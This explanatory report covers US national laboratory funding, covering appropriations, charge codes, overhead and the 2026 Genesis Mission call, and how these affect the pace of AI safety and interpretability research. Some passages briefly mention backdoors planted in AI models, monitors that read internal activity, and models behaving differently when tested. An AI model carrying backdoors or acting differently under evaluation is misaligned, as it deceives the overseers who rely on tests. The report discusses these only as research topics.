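# How project funding, overhead charges and proposal cycles affect the speed of research at US national laboratories

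## Who pays for research at a national laboratory and at an AI company

The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, work on nuclear weapons, basic physics, energy technology and large-scale computing. Most of their scientists charge their hours to projects that an office, agency or company has agreed to fund. Companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly pay their researchers out of the company's own budget. Both kinds of organisation employ people who could study whether AI systems are safe, and how those people are funded affects how soon they can begin an experiment and how easily they can abandon it.

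### The laboratories and the contractors that run them

The laboratory system began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. Each laboratory now comes under an office within the Department of Energy. *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015), the main volume of a review that Congress ordered, counted ten laboratories under the Office of Science and three (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) under the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear weapons. The other four were under offices for renewable energy, nuclear energy, fossil fuels and environmental clean-up.

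The government owns the laboratories but operates only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Each of the other 16 is run by a management and operating contractor, which employs the staff and may be a university, a group of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm. In principle, the Department of Energy decides what research the country needs and the contractor decides how to do it. Glauthier and colleagues found that this division had weakened by 2015, with the department writing its own rules even for low-risk matters such as human resources and business services.

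In law, these 16 laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run to meet long-term research needs that an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. Gallo (2026) describes the terms in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. A contract runs for up to five years, and after a review the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to the contractor. In return, a laboratory may not use its special access to government data and equipment to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability. An agency that wanted a laboratory to test AI models would therefore presumably have to explain why a private testing firm could not do the job.

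The contractors tend to keep their contracts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964, according to Gallo. Argonne's contract dates from 2006, and the Department of Energy's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* shows a five-year base term with 15 possible extensions, all of which the contractor earned. Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that the department signed a new contract with the same company, UChicago Argonne, when the extensions ran out in 2026.

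The contract gives the laboratory continuity but doesn't guarantee any individual scientist's pay. Money for the laboratory's work comes separately, mostly year by year, and is designated for a particular purpose.

### From Congress to a project

Congress funds the Department of Energy through the yearly Energy and Water Development appropriations bill. The department typically receives about 80% of the bill's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). A statement accompanying the bill divides the money among named programmes, projects and activities, and the department generally has to spend it on those.

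The budget for Advanced Scientific Computing Research shows how money from Congress reaches a laboratory. This Office of Science programme pays for supercomputers and the related mathematics and software. Congress gave it $1.116 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Funding by Congressional Control*. The department's *Funding by Site Detail* puts $248.8 million of that, a little over a fifth, at Argonne. The Office of Science also funds research outside the laboratories. In its budget request, the department told Congress that the office supports more than 21,000 researchers at the laboratories and more than 300 other institutions.

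The programme office splits each congressional line into budget and reporting codes, and the Department of Energy then adds funds to the laboratory contractor's contract code by code. For example, the department's *Contract No. DE-AC05-06OR23177 Modification No. 420*, a January 2023 amendment to the contract for the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, changes the total that the government has committed and lists the changes by code. Glauthier and colleagues counted these divisions at the Office of Science in fiscal year 2014. Three appropriations became 26 congressional lines, then 253 codes, then 1,054 separate pots of money once each code was broken down by place. Including money left from earlier years, the office was managing 2,120 pots.

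Ames, a small laboratory in Iowa, received $47.7 million in Department of Energy budget authority for fiscal year 2025. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) divides this among eight programme lines. The largest, for advanced materials and manufacturing, was $28 million, and the smallest, for oil and gas work, was $141,000. The total barely changed the next year, but a $1.4 million line for industrial technologies fell to zero and one for vehicles quadrupled. A materials scientist at Ames could therefore have lost a project even though the laboratory's total funding was steady.

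The Department of Energy can move money from one congressional line to another within limits set out in its *Budget Execution Topics and Accounting for Appropriations* (2026). It can make small shifts on its own authority. Above a threshold in the appropriations act, it needs approval from the White House budget office and must then give the congressional appropriations committees 30 days' notice. It cannot use the procedure to start a new programme. In 2015 the National Nuclear Security Administration told Glauthier and colleagues that each shift needing congressional approval took three to six months. These rules seldom affect a scientist who changes an experiment inside a funded project, but they limit what a sympathetic programme manager can offer when a new subject comes up mid-year.

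In the summer of 2026, a national laboratory team planning AI research could not be sure which Department of Energy office it would ask for money. The President's request for fiscal year 2027 would have moved $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to a proposed office for AI and quantum research, but the House of Representatives' bill gave the proposed office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, written for a June hearing. The request would have cut the Office of Science's budget from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, while the House bill would have raised it to $8.53 billion.

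A laboratory accounts for the money it receives by project. A *sponsor* is the office, agency or company that pays for a defined piece of work, such as the Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme when it pays Argonne to study faster simulation software. A *direct cost* belongs to one project, such as the 40 hours a mathematician spends on the software study in a week. *Overhead*, or indirect cost, is a shared cost that the laboratory spreads over its projects by percentage rates. For example, the guards at the gate protect every project, so every project pays towards them. A *charge code* is the account number of a funded project or an overhead pool, and the mathematician enters the study's code on her timesheet beside her 40 hours.

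Researchers see little of this process under *central funding*, in which the organisation pays a team from its general budget. For example, an AI company might cover a research group's salaries and computing for the year, so the group doesn't need a sponsor for each study. A manager inside the same organisation still decides how large the group is and what it may work on.

### Who paid in fiscal year 2025

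The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) is the best single source on who pays the laboratories, because it splits each laboratory's costs between the department and outside sponsors. Each laboratory may collect a small percentage of its costs to fund research that its own staff propose, and the department has to show Congress the costs on which it calculated that percentage. Work for an outside sponsor is called a Strategic Partnership Project, and the sponsor pays for it. In a 2008 guide for Oak Ridge's prospective customers, the department said that it recovers the full cost of such work.

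The 17 laboratories had $23.7 billion of costs in this base in fiscal year 2025. Outside sponsors paid $4.0 billion, or 17% of the total. The table shows nine of the laboratories, with amounts in millions of dollars. The shares are calculated from the department's figures.

| Laboratory | Paid by the department | Paid by outside sponsors | Total | Outside share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idaho | 1,369 | 598 | 1,967 | 30% |
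| Sandia | 3,438 | 1,405 | 4,843 | 29% |
| Pacific Northwest | 1,162 | 421 | 1,583 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge | 1,767 | 360 | 2,127 | 17% |
| Lawrence Livermore | 2,546 | 440 | 2,986 | 15% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 1,062 | 146 | 1,208 | 12% |
| Argonne | 1,085 | 121 | 1,206 | 10% |
| Los Alamos | 3,823 | 278 | 4,101 | 7% |
| Fermilab | 399 | 9 | 408 | 2% |
| All 17 laboratories | 19,679 | 4,008 | 23,687 | 17% |

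Funding at individual laboratories varies widely from the average. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has in effect one customer, since all of its department money in this base came from the Office of Science. Pacific Northwest received $446 million from the National Nuclear Security Administration, $286 million from the Office of Science, $177 million from the renewable energy office and smaller sums from many others, not counting outside sponsors. Sandia, Idaho, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest together did more than 70% of all the work for outside sponsors.

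Most of the outside money comes from other parts of the federal government. The Department of Defense paid about $2.4 billion of the $4.0 billion, including more than 90% of the funding for Sandia's outside work, and the Department of Homeland Security paid $262 million. According to data in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, which covers 15 of the laboratories for the same year, businesses funded about 1% of their research spending and the federal government funded 98%. The highest business share was just under 4%, at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which was renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”*, 2025). It would therefore be unusual for an AI company to pay a laboratory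 to study the company's models.

The laboratories spend more than the $23.7 billion base, which leaves out large construction projects with their own budget line, some exempt costs, and the $1.01 billion that the laboratories spent on research of their own choosing. For example, Fermilab's department budget authority for 2025 was $765 million, nearly twice the department costs in the table. Construction is probably a large part of the difference, though budget authority is permission to commit money and would not match a year's costs in any case. The department sorts the base by laboratory and sponsor, not by subject, so the base doesn't show how much went to research on AI or AI safety.

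### An experiment that changes as it goes

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test a model by giving it a fixed set of tasks and recording what it does. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a trained model computes on the way to an answer and try to work out how they produce its behaviour.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model refuses dangerous requests because of one particular pattern of internal activity. She records the model's activity on 200 dangerous requests and 200 ordinary ones, and finds a pattern that appears almost only with the dangerous ones. She then suppresses the pattern and runs the dangerous requests again. The model now answers most of those in English but still refuses the ones in French, so her hypothesis was too simple. Perhaps each language has its own pattern, or perhaps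 the pattern she found has more to do with English vocabulary than with danger. Testing either idea requires an experiment that she had no reason to plan the day before. On a small model, the whole process might take an afternoon, and she may repeat it a dozen times before she knows what her project is about.

This kind of work is sensitive to delays that would hardly affect a ten-year detector project. Research agility is how quickly and cheaply a team can start an experiment, change direction or stop, and each part can be measured, at least roughly.

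The time from idea to first experiment is the number of days between someone writing the question down and the first result coming back. For a national laboratory team without a suitable project already running, that includes the time spent finding a sponsor and getting a charge code. Teams at both laboratories and AI companies may also have to wait for a computer.

When a team changes direction, it spends working hours, money and waiting time to get from the plan it has funding for to the plan it now believes in. If the French result leads to one conversation with a manager, the change takes almost none of these. If a sponsor has to approve a new scope of work, the team spends hours revising the document and then waits weeks for an answer.

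A team's freedom to stop a line of research is harder to quantify. One workable measure is the share of the remaining budget that the team can move to other work without outside approval when it stops. A researcher who has no other funded project to charge her hours to has a reason to continue an experiment she no longer believes in.

A team could do well on all of these and still produce poor research. Defending a plan to outsiders takes time, but it may also stop a team from spending a year on a bad idea. The two questions are therefore how much the laboratories' way of paying for work slows safety and interpretability research compared with central funding, and whether it suits some kinds of safety research better.

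## Winning a sponsor's money and changing the plan after the award

A laboratory scientist with a new idea and no suitable charge code has to find someone to pay for the work. Besides applying to the laboratory's own research fund, she can propose the idea to a Department of Energy programme office, enter a competition the department has announced, find a sponsor outside the department, or sign a joint research agreement with a company. The routes differ in who picks the subject and how many people must agree before she can charge time to the project.

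### Four routes to a charge code

A laboratory proposes work to a programme office in a *field work proposal*, which sets out the scope and budget. The office sets the broad subject, within the purposes that Congress has named. A scientist will usually talk to the programme manager before writing the proposal, and the manager may send the finished version to outside reviewers. If the office agrees to pay, the department authorises the work under the laboratory's existing contract and adds the money, and the laboratory opens a charge code. Research projects often run for about three years, but the money tends to arrive a year at a time or in smaller instalments. For a new subject, the slowest step is probably finding money that the office hasn't already promised, which can mean waiting for the next budget year.

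In a competitive call, the Department of Energy publishes the subjects, the deadline and the size of the awards. Reviewers score the applications, and department officials choose among them. Some calls are open only to laboratories, while others, such as the Genesis Mission call, are also open to universities and companies. A winning laboratory still gets its money in the usual way. In the call document, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the department told laboratories that it would pay them directly, for example through the field work proposal system, and that the call's administrative rules would not apply to them. A winning university had to sign a new agreement.

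In a Strategic Partnership Project, the outside sponsor sets the subject, but the department has to approve the work. Its contracting officer checks that the project fits the laboratory's missions, won't disrupt the department's own programmes and won't put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms. A sponsor outside the federal government normally pays in advance, because the laboratory can't use the department's money to cover someone else's project. The funding lasts as long as the agreement with the sponsor.

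Suppose an agency wants a laboratory to test whether a language model can help a novice make a nerve agent. The agency can specify the test in detail, and if an existing agreement with the laboratory covers such work, the team might start within weeks. A first-time sponsor would have to agree on terms first, and how long that took would depend partly on the sponsor's lawyers and the department's officials.

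Under a cooperative research and development agreement, the laboratory and a company choose the subject together and share the work. The company can contribute money, staff or equipment, and the laboratory can contribute staff time and equipment but can't pay the company. Federal technology transfer law gives the department 30 days to approve a proposed agreement, reject it or ask for changes. Much of the delay comes before that, while the two sides negotiate over patents, liability and confidential data. An AI company could use such an agreement to let laboratory scientists examine the inside of a model that it doesn't release to the public. The scientists would still need a charge code, so if the company contributed no cash, a programme office would have to pay for their hours.

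Only the competitive call has a public calendar, so it offers the best evidence on how long a team waits.

### The Genesis Mission call of 2026

The Genesis Mission is the federal government's programme, led by the Department of Energy, to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the department opened its first large competition on 17 March 2026, according to *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The department expected to award $293.76 million across 21 topics, including nuclear fusion, critical minerals and scientific software.

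The Genesis Mission offered two sizes of award. A Phase I project would get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI could improve a piece of scientific work. A Phase II project would last three years and have a larger team. In the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), officials estimated that a Phase II award would total $6 million to $15 million.

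| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the call opened |
|---|---|---:|
| 17 March | The department opens the call | 0 |
| 20 March | Berkeley Lab's internal deadline for scientists who want to lead a proposal | 3 |
| 10 April | The department amends the call and adds instructions for Phase II | 24 |
| 1 May | Phase I applications due | 45 |
| 19 May | Phase II applications due | 63 |
| 1 July | Start date for Phase I budgets | 106 |
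| 22 July | The department selects 278 projects | 127 |
| 8 October | The department announces 12 more Phase II awards and six more Phase I projects | 205 |
| 17 December | Phase I teams' applications for Phase II due | 275 |

The department did not ask Phase I applicants for a pre-proposal, but a laboratory might still require one from its own scientists. Each institution could lead only one application in each of the call's 99 focus areas, so a laboratory had to choose among its staff. In *Genesis Mission RFA Town Hall Today at Noon* (2026), Berkeley Lab gave scientists who wanted to lead a proposal until Friday 20 March to fill in a short form, and promised results within the following week. A scientist who first read the call the next Monday could no longer lead a proposal but could still join another team.

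The winners of this internal round had about five weeks to write their applications. The Department of Energy's updated notice of *The Genesis Mission* (2026) moved the deadline from 28 April to 1 May. In that time, each team had to find partners, because Phase I required institutions from at least two of three groups: national laboratories or scientific user facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. Each partner had to sign a letter of commitment. The lead scientist needed a permanent or indefinitely renewable post, which would exclude most postdoctoral researchers, and could lead only one application in the whole competition. A laboratory also needed written authorisation from the federal official responsible for its contract. The department warned that it could reject applications from the weapons laboratories and a few others without review if this authorisation was missing.

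The Department of Energy had wanted work to begin by 1 July, but it announced its selections three weeks after that date, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Laboratories led 87 of the 278 projects, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The department gave no date for the money to arrive. It warned that selection was not a commitment to pay and that it could cancel negotiations with a winner for any reason. A laboratory team waited at least 127 days from the opening of the call to selection, and then waited again for a work authorisation and a charge code.

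The Department of Energy took 82 days from the Phase I deadline to make its selections. That is a long time compared with an interpretability experiment that takes an afternoon, but it may be quick for a competition of this size. The department said that the call drew the largest response to any funding opportunity in its history. For winners other than laboratories, it prepared standard agreements that it would not negotiate. It was still revising the sample agreements on 20 July, two days before the announcement, according to its listing for *The Genesis Mission* (2026) on the government's grants website.

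The odds of winning are less clear than the dates. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* cites a senior department official's count of about 5,000 submissions. If each was a separate proposal, the success rate would be between 5% and 6%. But the department encouraged every institution in a team to submit its own copy of the application, and the official may have been counting copies. If the average team had three institutions and each sent a copy, the rate would be nearer 17%. Neither figure includes the ideas that laboratories turned down internally.

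Four laboratories account for 40 of the 87 Genesis Mission projects led by laboratories. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* lists 16 projects that the laboratory leads and another 26 in which it is a partner. Berkeley Lab leads 13 and Los Alamos seven, according to MeriTalk. The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads four of its 12, according to its announcement, *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). A scientist's chance of getting money from a call may therefore depend a good deal on how well her laboratory organises its response.

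The larger awards took longer. The Department of Energy announced 12 of them on 8 October, 142 days after the Phase II deadline (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). They total $159 million, an average of about $13 million, and laboratories lead four of them. With the six extra Phase I projects, the department counted 297 projects in the programme's first year.

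A Phase I team soon has to seek more money. The department planned to review each project about six months after it started and to advance only a small fraction to Phase II. The rest would end after nine months. Teams could ask for up to three extra months before the review. But Phase II applications are due in December, 148 days after the July selections. On the published dates, a team that started in August would have to apply after about four months of research, before its six-month review. A team that passed the review would still depend on how much money Congress provided for its subject in fiscal year 2027.

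In nine months, a scientist with an exploratory question can try an idea and drop it without much loss. But because the time is short, she may choose the experiment most likely to produce a good number by December.

### Room for safety and interpretability work

The department focused the Genesis call on AI as a tool for science and asked most applicants to show that AI could speed up discovery in a particular field. At least three topics, all under its computing research programme, also allowed work on the AI systems themselves.

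The topic closest to AI safety was cybersecurity. In one focus area, the department asked for tools that automatically probe scientific AI models for weaknesses and then make the models harder to attack. In another, it asked for systems that detect attacks on a model as they happen, during training or use. Its example was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can later trigger. A third focus area covered tampering with the data used to train or run models.

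An interpretability researcher could have made a reasonable case under the second of these. If a backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity, a monitor that reads that activity might catch an attack that isn't visible in the model's answers. But the department asked for methods that protect models dedicated to science, so she would probably have had to work on a model that predicts, say, how fusion plasma behaves, and then argue separately that her method would also work on a general-purpose chatbot.

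The call also included a focus area on trustworthy AI for scientific software, which covered guarantees of numerical correctness and diagnostics that people could interpret. Another focus area covered models with provably better mathematical reasoning. Both concern whether a scientist can rely on an AI system's output, which is part of safety in a broad sense. Neither covered why a language model refuses some dangerous requests and answers others, or whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

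Argonne could lead only one application per focus area, so if it wanted to lead a proposal on detecting attacks, the interpretability idea had to beat every other Argonne idea on that topic before the department's reviewers could see it. The researcher could not ask the department whether her idea was in scope, because officials declined to tell any applicant this, in order to treat them all equally. The department also required that teams be able to publish the results of all work under the call. This suits most interpretability research but would rule out a study of dangerous model capabilities whose findings the laboratory had to keep secret.

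The published winners include little that looks like safety research. None of Pacific Northwest's 16 project descriptions mentions it. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes all 12 of the October awards, and the closest to safety research is an Argonne project that uses AI to write, optimise and verify software for supercomputers. A short description is weak evidence about what a team will do day to day. Pacific Northwest's project on AI monitoring of a molten salt reactor, for example, could easily include a study of why the AI system raises false alarms. Still, a researcher working mainly on the safety of general-purpose AI would have found the Genesis call a poor fit.

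### What a team can change without asking

Within the agreed scope, a funded laboratory team can usually change the order of its experiments, drop a method that isn't working or swap one open model for another without approval from outside the laboratory. It needs the department's agreement to change the authorised scope, the total cost or the end date. For a Strategic Partnership Project or a company agreement, the partner has to agree too. Universities with ordinary federal grants similarly need advance approval to change a project's scope or objectives, even if the budget stays the same.

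A well-written scope can therefore save a team months. The researcher described earlier had an explanation of a model's refusals that held in English but not in French. If her project's scope is to "identify internal mechanisms of refusal in language models", she can start on the French result the same afternoon. If the scope commits her to building a detector for harmful English requests, with a demonstration in month six, the French result is a distraction she has no money to pursue. The vaguer wording would be better for her, but a programme manager comparing 50 proposals may well prefer the one that promises a detector.

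Under the Genesis call's general guidance to applicants, the department treats a request for more money as a renewal only if the project's senior leadership and the fundamental nature of the research stay much the same. Otherwise the team has to submit a new application, which could happen to a team that followed its results into a new field during the award. Even a renewal competes with all the other applications and needs the same amount of preparation.

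Some of the laboratories' partners have tighter terms. The department offered Genesis winners outside the laboratories two kinds of agreement. Under one, it reimburses their costs, much as with a research grant. Under the other, it pays only when the winner completes an agreed milestone. A company paid by milestone has a strong reason to finish the planned demonstration, even after its laboratory partner has concluded that the underlying method is wrong.

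Moving money between projects is harder than changing an experiment. Suppose a team of four has $400,000 from the department's computing programme to study tampering with AI models, and $300,000 from its nuclear energy office to build an AI monitor for reactors. After five months, the reactor data prove poor and the tampering work is going well, so the team would like to move $100,000 from the reactor project to the tampering study. But the two grants come from different lines in Congress's budget, and neither programme manager can give money to the other. The transfer would require a formal procedure that nobody is likely to start for $100,000. The team will probably spend the reactor money on reactors, so its freedom to stop, by the measure set out earlier, is close to zero.

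At an AI company, a manager could make the same change in a conversation, if she controlled both pieces of work.

These divisions also affected the Genesis call. On 10 April, the department removed two of its offices from three focus areas because the offices had no money in the competition. One of the three areas then disappeared entirely, 24 days after the call opened and 21 days before applications were due. The department also closed 12 focus areas to Phase II applications for the year. Any team that had spent three weeks on a proposal that was no longer eligible had to change its plan before applying.

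### The argument over federal control

Glauthier and colleagues, whose commission had counted 2,120 separate pots of money in the Office of Science, thought in 2015 that the Department of Energy controlled its funds too closely. They recommended fewer and larger pots, bigger instalments, and longer timelines with fewer milestones. They also wanted to let the laboratories move money in many cases by notifying the department instead of asking permission.

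Each of these would help an exploratory team in a different way. A bigger instalment lets a laboratory promise a new hire a year of work instead of three months. With fewer milestones, a team less often has to choose between doing an experiment it no longer believes in and explaining why it hasn't done it. Notification removes the wait, but in the example of the two projects it would help only if both pots of money came under the same congressional line, because the commission wanted flexibility within the law and the department can't waive a limit that Congress has set.

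The commission proposed that each laboratory agree on a yearly operating plan with the department and receive clearly defined authority in return for openness and good results. Laboratories that earned the department's trust would get more freedom, and the others would stay under closer supervision. The commission also recommended that, for unclassified work without nuclear or other serious hazards, laboratories follow ordinary federal, state and industry standards instead of the department's own rules. Much interpretability research on public models would presumably qualify.

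The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, has long argued instead that the government supervises its nuclear laboratories and their contractors too little. Supporters of that view can point to the July 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found that federal officials at the site had relied too much on the contractor's assurances about security. Three years later, the commission wanted the department to make more use of contractors' internal checks, though it also said many laboratories needed to improve them.

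Y-12 is good evidence against relaxing supervision of uranium, but much weaker evidence that a programme manager should have to approve a new experiment on a small language model. Accountability is a better argument for controlling research budgets. The government reimburses the contractors' costs, so without fixed purposes and some outside check, a laboratory could take money for reactor safety and spend it on whatever its managers found more interesting. This applies to AI research as much as to any other kind. The argument supports checking what a laboratory did with the money, but it doesn't obviously support making a team wait for permission to change its plan, since the laboratory can report the change the week after making it.

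The harder cases are in between, such as a team that tests whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon. Its work may be cheap and quick but also hazardous. Few people on either side of this argument would want the team to change its plan without telling anyone.

Glauthier and colleagues were not optimistic that their proposals would succeed where earlier ones had failed. They reviewed more than 50 past reports on the laboratories, found that the reports repeated much the same criticisms, and concluded that none had produced comprehensive change.

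The Department of Energy made another attempt in August 2026, when it announced in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that it was revising its directives, the internal rules that laboratories must follow under their contracts. It had reviewed selected directives that govern day-to-day field operations. The department said it was updating outdated and duplicate requirements so that scientists could spend more time on research, and that it was acting on more than three decades of outside recommendations.

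The announcement does not mention proposals, work authorisations, dividing budgets or moving money between programmes. The revision may save a laboratory scientist some hours of paperwork, and it might let her set up equipment or buy a computer more quickly. But as the department describes it, the revision would not get her a charge code any sooner. The department could speed up some of its own approval steps by changing its rules, but not the steps that Congress requires.

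### Late budgets, a shutdown and cancelled awards

The federal budget year starts on 1 October, often before Congress has passed its spending bills. Congress then usually passes a stopgap law, which lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate but generally stops them from starting anything new. A laboratory team can continue a project that is already running, but a new proposal has to wait even if the programme manager likes it.

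For fiscal year 2026, Congress failed to pass even a stopgap budget on time, and much of the government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The department's full-year budget became law only in January, nearly four months into the fiscal year. Less than two months later, the department opened the Genesis call, using new money and money left from earlier years. It's hard to say how much sooner the call would have opened if the budget had been on time, since the President created the programme only in late November.

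The shutdown affected laboratory staff much less than federal staff, because the contractors could keep paying their scientists from money the department had already committed. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent home about 1,400 of its federal employees starting on 20 October. Weapons laboratory scientists in the middle of a project might have noticed little, but those who needed a federal signature to start one had to wait.

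In 2025, grantees risked having their awards cancelled, a risk the laboratories mostly escaped. In May, the department said it would review large awards to outside organisations, beginning with 179 awards worth more than $15 billion. On 2 October, it announced it was ending 321 awards worth about $7.6 billion. These were grants and similar agreements with companies, universities and states, and they came from its offices for energy technology, manufacturing and the electricity grid, not from the Office of Science. A laboratory's own work comes under its operating contract, so the cancellations could affect it mainly when it was a partner in someone else's project. The equivalent risk for a laboratory is that a programme loses its budget, as happened to the industrial technologies line at Ames.

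Both groups depend on the department's programme managers and contracting officers, and thousands of the department's employees left in 2025, many of them through a government-wide resignation scheme. Fewer officials handling the same number of proposals would probably take longer. But a smaller staff handled a record number of applications to the Genesis call and missed its target date by three weeks, which is some evidence that the damage was limited, at least for work that the department's leaders cared about. An unsolicited field work proposal on interpretability would not have had that priority, and may have waited longer because the same manager was busy with the Genesis call.

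## Charging and pricing a researcher's hours

A laboratory scientist has to account for the time she spends on each charge code. The laboratory charges her hours to a sponsor, adding benefits and overhead. Timesheet rules limit what she can work on day to day, and overhead reduces the number of scientists a budget can pay for.

### Where each hour goes

A laboratory has to charge each hour to the project that benefits from it, because each sponsor agreed to pay for particular work. Suppose a mathematician spends a week on an AI monitor for reactors but charges the time to a study of simulation software. The study's sponsor has paid for work it didn't ask for, possibly with money that Congress gave for another purpose. The laboratory's records also understate the cost of the reactor monitor, so the laboratory may request too little money in its next reactor proposal.

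Auditors watch labour charges closely because they are hard to check. When a team buys a computer, an auditor can read the price on the supplier's invoice and inspect the machine, but there is no equivalent for an hour of thinking. *Time and Effort Reporting for Commercial Organizations*, a policy for companies from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, gives this reason for strict controls. It applies equally well to laboratories.

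Berkeley Lab's *Time and Labor Reporting* (2026) describes how its staff report their hours. A full-time salaried scientist fills in one timecard a month, in units of half a day. She enters a total for each project and doesn't have to report which days she worked on it. She then certifies that the card is accurate, her supervisor approves it, and the laboratory closes the period. Hourly staff, and salaried staff in engineering, safety and facilities, report in quarter-hours. Supervisors give scientists the codes to use, according to Berkeley Lab's *LETS Training & Resources*.

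Reporting time in half-days gives a scientist a little freedom. She can spend 40 minutes checking an idea from outside her project without recording it on her time card. But an experiment that takes an afternoon, like the one on French refusals, needs another charge code if it falls outside the agreed scope.

A scientist may divide her year among several charge codes. Laboratories plan this in *full-time equivalents* (FTEs). One FTE is a full working year for one person, or the same amount of work split among several people. Suppose a scientist works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave. Her division might plan 900 hours (0.5 FTE) for a study of tampering with AI models, 540 hours (0.3 FTE) for a reactor monitor and 360 hours (0.2 FTE) for simulation software. A sponsor who pays for one FTE on the tampering study could therefore get two people working half-time, each with deadlines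 on other projects.

The plan is only a forecast. Berkeley Lab staff can look up their planned and past hours in the lab's *Effort Distribution Report*, but they must report the hours they actually worked. If the tampering study takes 70% of the scientist's time in March instead of 50%, she must charge 70% to the study, and its money runs out sooner. She and her supervisor can then revise the plan for later months.

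A scientist can also correct hours charged to the wrong project. Berkeley Lab asks staff to report these errors within 90 days. An analyst in the division makes the change, the scientist and her manager have five working days to object, and large corrections need further approval. Fermilab's *Changing timecards* requires a written justification and the division's approval. These procedures are for making the record match the work, so a team cannot use them to move the cost of June's work to a project that still has money in August.

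Working longer hours doesn't solve the problem either. Berkeley Lab gives the example of a scientist who works 200 hours in a month when her timecard allows 176. She spent 40 hours on one project and 80 on each of two others, so she scales these down to 36, 70 and 70. If she had instead spent the 40 hours, mostly in the evenings, on an interpretability question that had no charge code, a strict reading of the rule would assign a fifth of her month to work nobody has agreed to pay for. She might reasonably regard the evenings as her own time, but that would be harder to argue if she used the laboratory's computers and published the result as laboratory research.

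### Reading, proposals and time between projects

Some of a scientist's work doesn't belong to any one project. Berkeley Lab pays for much of it from two overhead pools. The first covers the management of the scientist's division, under the rules in the lab's *Organization Burden* (2023). The second covers the management of the larger group that includes that division, under the lab's *Associate Lab Directorate (ALD) Area Burden Costs* (2023). Both pools can pay for training, for reviewing proposals and for seeking new business on behalf of the whole division or group, but not for research and development.

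If a scientist reads a paper to choose a method for a funded study, the study's sponsor pays for the time. Reading with no project in mind is harder to charge. A division could treat some of it as training or career development, but a physicist who wanted to spend three weeks reading about interpretability to decide whether to move into the field would have no obvious code to charge the hours to.

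It is also unclear whether the pools can pay for proposal writing. They can cover general business development but not assignments that benefit a specific project. A division might reasonably count a proposal as business development, since the project doesn't exist yet. But a pilot experiment for the proposal is research, so neither pool can pay for it. This is awkward for interpretability work, where an afternoon's experiment may be the quickest way to learn whether a proposal is worth writing.

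A scientist whose project ends before the next one begins doesn't immediately lose her pay, because both pools can cover the wages of "staff between assignments". But the pools exclude research, so she has no code to charge for running experiments during the gap unless she wins money from the laboratory's own research fund. She could take a course, or perhaps help with proposals.

Managers also have a reason to keep these gaps short. Suppose a division's projects pay $10 million a year in wages and benefits, and a scientist who costs $200,000 a year has no project for three months. The $50,000 for her time goes into the division's overhead and adds about 0.5% to the cost of everyone else's time. Ten such gaps at once would add about 5%.

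Berkeley Lab sets these rates in advance, from forecast costs, and aims to break even. If the forecast is wrong enough, it can change a rate retroactively from the start of the fiscal year, so a project could pay more for hours its team worked months earlier. The pools can also absorb small, unexpected costs when a project ends, but Berkeley Lab expects a major research programme to pay for its own closure. A scientist facing a long gap in funding would probably have to find hours on a colleague's project or leave.

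### Mischarged hours at Sandia

In 2021, a manager at Sandia told staff to charge hours to a code they weren't working on, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Regarding Timekeeping and Personnel Practices at Sandia National Laboratories* (2024). He ran the department that includes the badge office, which issues passes and processes classified visits to the laboratory.

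The trouble began when the pandemic cut the number of incoming classified visits, so the office charged less than planned to the code for processing them. In March 2021, a director emailed managers that security spending was far below budget. He wrote that because half the fiscal year had gone, they would need two extra FTEs for the rest of it to make up for each one missing.

One employee told investigators that he normally spent two hours a week on classified visits but began charging two hours a day after the manager's instruction. Sandia's timekeeping data supported him, showing no charges to the code before that week and an average of 2.1 hours a day from then through September, or 211 hours in total. A colleague had charged 325.5 extra hours since July 2020.

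The office also charged 330.5 hours of overtime to the code in five months, compared with 91 hours in the previous three and a half years. The inspector general concluded that staff had charged overtime for training, time they hadn't worked and breaks Sandia had already paid for. The inspector general questioned the full cost, $34,796.

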